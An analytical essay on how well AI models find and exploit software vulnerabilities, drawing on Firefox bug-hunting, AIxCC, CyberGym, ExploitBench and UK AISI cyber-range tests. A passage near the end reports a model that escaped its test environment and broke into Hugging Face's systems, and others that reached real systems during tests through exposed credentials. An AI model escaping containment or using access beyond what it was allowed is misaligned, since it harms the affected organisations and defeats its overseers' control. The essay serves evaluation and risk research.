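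But a more elaborate scaffold isn't always better. Park and Yun compared their four-stage version of AFuzz with a single agent that had the same guidance but organised its own work. At the highest reasoning effort, the single agent found eight bugs for about $1,000, while the four-stage version found three. With 100 bug reports each and no fixed budget, they found eight and nine. The single agent still had tools for running code, but it didn't need researchers to divide up the task.

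### Firefox: models that read the code

The strongest evidence against crediting the older tools comes from Firefox, which Mozilla and outside researchers have fuzzed for years. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high-severity. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), Anthropic had sent Mozilla 112 reports in total. TechRadar reported an earlier statement by Anthropic that the model found flaws "out of the box without task-specific tooling, custom scaffolding, or specialized prompting".

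Mozilla then built its own system and later ran it with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had released to only a few organisations. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Mythos Preview found 271 of these bugs, which Mozilla fixed in Firefox 150. Another 41 came from outside reports. Mozilla found the remaining 111 internally. Mythos Preview found about a third of those, which were fixed in other releases, other models found about a third, and techniques such as fuzzing found the rest.

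The models found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or 82%, while fuzzing and Mozilla's other internal methods found fewer than 40. Here the model chose what to test. Mozilla pointed it at a file, told it there was a bug, and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. One bug, which fuzzers had missed for years, needed a table with more than 65,535 rows to overflow a 16-bit field. Another was 20 years old. Many were sandbox escapes, which Mozilla calls notoriously difficult to find with fuzzing.

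In Firefox, the model identified the suspected bugs, and older tools helped check them. Mozilla built the system on top of its fuzzing infrastructure, and the model had to run its test cases to separate real bugs from plausible mistakes. Earlier attempts to have GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 review code without running it had produced too many false alarms. Mozilla credits the improvement to both more capable models and better techniques for directing them, but doesn't say how much each contributed.

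Mythos's advantage over people was speed and volume. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Mozilla as saying it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

The April figures don't come from a test that gave the models and fuzzing equal budgets. Mozilla doesn't give the cost of running the models, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A new method also tends to do best at first, when it can find flaws that older methods have missed for years. AFL did very well on SQLite in 2015, but by 2024 Google Project Zero thought it had reached a natural saturation point there. Models may follow the same pattern in Firefox, so one month's total is a poor guide to how many more flaws they will find than fuzzing does in a typical year.

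## Does finding flaws show a growing ability to attack?

The flaws that models found in Firefox went to Mozilla, which fixed them. An attacker with the same list would have had a good start but a lot of work left to do.

### What the projects supplied and what they left out

The systems in OSS-Fuzz-gen, Big Sleep and AIxCC had help that an attacker may lack, and they stopped well short of a successful attack.

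| | In the three projects | In an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Full source code | Sometimes only the compiled program, or a website on someone else's server |
| Build | A working copy, usually with a sanitizer | The victim's version, with no sanitizer to reveal errors |
| Way in | In AIxCC, ready fuzz targets for nearly every project | Some route by which the victim's program will process the input |
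| Goal | A crash, then a report or a patch | Control of a machine, stolen data or disruption |
| Opposition | None | Software defences, monitoring and security staff |

For open-source software, the first two rows matter less than they seem to, because anyone can download SQLite, build it with a sanitizer and use the public fuzz targets from OSS-Fuzz. This help matters much more when the target is a commercial program or a website whose code is secret.

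BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?* reports a test of that harder case. Each model attacks 100 practice web services without seeing any source code, and a service counts as solved only if the model completes all four stages. As of late November 2026, the top-ranked model, Claude Opus 5, had solved 22. Current AI can probably do better, because the ranking doesn't include Anthropic's Mythos or Fable. BB Arena also sells similar exercises for training AI, so it has a commercial interest in tests that are hard for models.

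Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second full *International AI Safety Report* that results from tests on source code "do not reliably transfer" to settings where attackers can't see the code, and that most evaluations test isolated skills rather than a whole attack. One AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level hacking contest but solved nothing in a professional one. In longer attacks, AI systems ran irrelevant commands, lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. The warnings about source code and isolated skills both apply to AIxCC, but the chapter doesn't say so when it gives its 77% figure shortly afterwards.

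Skill at one stage is also a poor guide to skill at another. In *BountyBench*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) scored detecting, exploiting and patching separately, using 40 real flaws that had earned bounties of up to $30,485. OpenAI's Codex CLI patched 90% of them but exploited only 32.5%, even though each exploit task specified the flaw. The researchers' own agents were more balanced, exploiting 40% to 67.5% and patching 45% to 60%. AIxCC didn't score exploits.

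### How realistic were the inserted flaws?

In *AIxCC curl details*, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the download tool curl, describes six synthetic vulnerabilities that AIxCC's organisers added to curl's code. Three were nearly identical null pointer errors in code for network protocols that the organisers had made up. Such an error normally lets an attacker crash the program but do nothing more. In another, the code copied part of a web server's reply into a 64-byte space without checking that it would fit, much like the caption in the PIC1 example.

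Stenberg found the flaws "rather straight forward" and thought future contests should use harder ones. He said he hadn't looked much at the other projects, whose flaws may have been harder. He also suspected that the real difficulty was the number of other possible bugs that such tools report. Curl had recently received more than 600 from one company's AI scanner.

A high score on made-up protocols is a poor guide to how many useful flaws an attacker would find in a mature project such as curl. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms, though other AI tools had already scanned the code, so the easier flaws were probably gone. The real flaws that AIxCC's systems found incidentally are a better guide than such scores.

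### Capability, risk and the dual-use reply

In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) object to treating any capability score as a measure of risk. They argue that a risk assessment has to identify a possible harm and estimate its frequency and severity. A benchmark identifies the harm and provides part of the information needed to estimate its frequency. Frequency also depends on whether attackers adopt the tool, which they will do if it cuts costs, allows more attacks at once, requires less expertise or helps them evade defences.

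Lukošiūtė and Swanda use phishing as a cautionary example. Models could write convincing phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, perhaps because writing the email was never the hard part. In their own experiment, they put 100 technical questions that an attacker might ask to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models complied with at least 90% of the questions and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. The researchers still judged the risk moderate, because the answers sped up known techniques but wouldn't enable a novice to complete an attack.

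They also want evaluators to compare models with the tools attackers already have. This comparison makes a large difference for AIxCC, because fuzzers are free and a plain one could have found more than half of the flaws the finalists found.

The critique is a stronger objection to predictions of more attacks than to the claim that AI is becoming more capable. Lukošiūtė and Swanda concede that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become dangerous, so broad testing may serve as an early warning. But they argue that researchers still have to decide which dangers to study first.

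A stronger defence of the assessments is that discovery is a necessary and laborious step in many attacks. To break into a fully updated system through a software flaw, an attacker needs one that the maintainers haven't fixed, and finding it can take an expert weeks. Anything that reduces that work helps attackers, even if it does nothing else for them. Attackers can also use the same finds as defenders. The query that Big Sleep's team reported to SQLite's developers would have been just as good a starting point for an exploit.

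Who benefits then depends on who acts first. Bengio and colleagues think access to the models will partly determine this, and they note that defenders in critical sectors need quality checks on AI tools while attackers don't. So far, defenders have made heavy use of the new finds. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October 2026. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. But a published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users are slow to install it.

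Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the agency, none of the weaknesses involved was new. The dual-use reply is therefore right about zero-day attacks, but the attacks the NCSC described didn't need the skill AIxCC and Big Sleep tested.

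### Why the results don't form a trend line

OSS-Fuzz-gen found 26 flaws in 2024, and Mythos Preview found 271 in Firefox in 2026. This does not show a tenfold improvement, because the model, scaffold, budget and target all changed, and any of them could explain part of the rise. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly warns that formal benchmarks are "not a common scale".

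Increased spending on searches can by itself cause a spike in the number of vulnerabilities found. Epoch AI counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organisations, and the total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after Mythos Preview appeared. But Anthropic had launched the model with Project Glasswing, which offered partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. AISLE, a security startup, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic showcased.

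### Tests that change only the model

The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* cited one comparison that kept almost everything except the model the same. *HonestCyberEval* (Ristea, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2024) used the Nginx web server from AIxCC's semifinal, with its 14 inserted flaws. For each flaw, the researchers repaired the other 13 and gave the model the faulty file, the code of the fuzz target and the name of the sanitizer error to trigger. The model wrote an input without the help of a fuzzer. If the input failed, the model criticised the attempt and tried again, up to a limit of eight.

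OpenAI's o1-preview triggered 11 of the 14 flaws (79%), GPT-4o triggered three (21%), and the smaller o1-mini triggered two (14%). The o1-preview run also cost less than GPT-4o's ($31 versus $75) because it needed fewer attempts.

Fourteen flaws in one program is a small sample, but the gap between the two models probably wasn't luck. The newer model triggered all three flaws that GPT-4o did, plus eight more. If the models were equally good and the flaws independent, there would be about a 0.8% chance (2 × (1/2)⁸) that all eight differences would favour the same model.

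The models never entered the AIxCC contest, and they didn't have to search for the vulnerabilities because Ristea and colleagues told them which file to read and which error to cause. The 2025 report nevertheless described the result as o1 "autonomously detecting" 79% of vulnerabilities on AIxCC. Some failures were near misses that a fuzzer could have used, so the gap might have been smaller in a combined system.

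A later version of the paper gives o1-preview a score of 93%, or 13 of 14 flaws. That differs by two flaws from its score in the earlier version, and is higher than the score of the full o1 model that followed o1-preview. The experiment was good evidence of progress between two models in 2024, but both are now long outdated.

*CyberGym* (2025) is a much larger test of a similar skill, with 1,507 known flaws from 188 projects. The model gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. In 2025, GPT-5 succeeded on 22.0% with extended reasoning and 7.7% without, so the same model's score depends on how much computing it is allowed to use. Anthropic reported 83.1% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (Gibson, 2026) reports 97% in August 2026 for a security company's complete system, so that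 score reflects the scaffold as well as the model.

Even allowing for different set-ups, a rise from 22% to more than 80% within about a year is hard to explain without much better models. But CyberGym can no longer show much more growth. Epoch AI considers it essentially saturated, partly because about 5% of the descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. It also never required models to discover flaws. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) has since introduced a test in which an agent must find, prove and patch 920 real flaws.

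### Direct evidence from 2026

The fuzzing projects stopped at finding flaws, while newer tests measure how well models can exploit them. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit building. On this combined measure, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. Epoch AI couldn't find an equally clear jump in discovery, where the model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. Anyone who judged attack ability by counting discovered flaws could therefore have missed the larger change, which was in exploit building.

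Two of the benchmarks were hard enough to separate the leading models. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, leaves the standard defences on and scores how much control over the program a model gains. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 vs Claude Mythos for Cybersecurity* quotes OpenAI's figures of 73.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5. ExploitGym has 898 flaws and switches the standard defences off in its main setting. Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* (2026) gives OpenAI's result of 48.5% for a specialised model released in November. The benchmark's creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow a full exploit, so this result is about 70% to 80% of the maximum possible score.

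Both benchmarks still tell the model about the flaw, but according to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber chapter in Anthropic's system card, Mythos Preview has also found zero-day vulnerabilities in open- and closed-source software and written working exploits for them with minimal human steering. The closed-source findings answer part of the objection about source code, though the evidence comes from the model's developer.

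The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether AI models can carry out whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", an attack on a small and weakly defended company network. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed it in six of ten attempts in May, and a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten. People who tried such models in real environments that month were less impressed by their independence. *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (Axios, 2026) reports that the models could still need significant human expertise.

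AISI then built Zero Energy, a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route to a takeover. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) puts the count at 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, whose last run stopped because of an unrelated fault. GPT-5.6 Sol had come within a point of Mythos Preview on ExploitBench but failed every time on Zero Energy, so writing good exploits was evidently not enough to take over this network.

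The conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled their cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the model's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so an attacker could afford many failed attempts.

OpenAI's risk ratings have also risen since it rated o1 low-risk. A model now reaches the company's highest level, Critical, if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many hardened systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Finding flaws alone doesn't qualify a model for that rating. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it couldn't rule out this level, and it later classified GPT-6 Cyber as Critical.

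Evidence from outside the laboratory is patchier. Bengio and colleagues cite an AI developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had automated 80–90% of the work of an intrusion. As of February 2026, they knew of no fully autonomous attack in the real world. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes such an attack in July 2026, in which a model found new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Booz Allen sells cyber services and so has a commercial interest in the threat, but OpenAI also refers to the incident. Models from four developers reached real systems during tests that summer. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

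### Does this make the earlier inference sound?

The assessors were right that AI was getting better at attack. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC described a "major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability", and a test of attack supported that judgement.

AIxCC and Big Sleep supported the same conclusion much less strongly. When AIxCC ended in August 2025, its finalists had found most of the inserted flaws, but no model completed The Last Ones until the following April. During those eight months, anyone who used the contest to measure attack ability would have overestimated what models could do alone against even a weakly defended network.

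The results look more useful as an early warning. Discovery improved first and attack followed, as one would expect if both depend on understanding code. This supports the more modest inference that models getting better at finding flaws will probably get better at using them. We can't tell from one sequence how reliable the warning is, and in the phishing case the capability arrived without the expected rise in attacks, at least in the first year. To test the link, evaluators would have to follow the same models through discovery, exploit-writing and a cyber range, with the scaffold and budget fixed at each stage.
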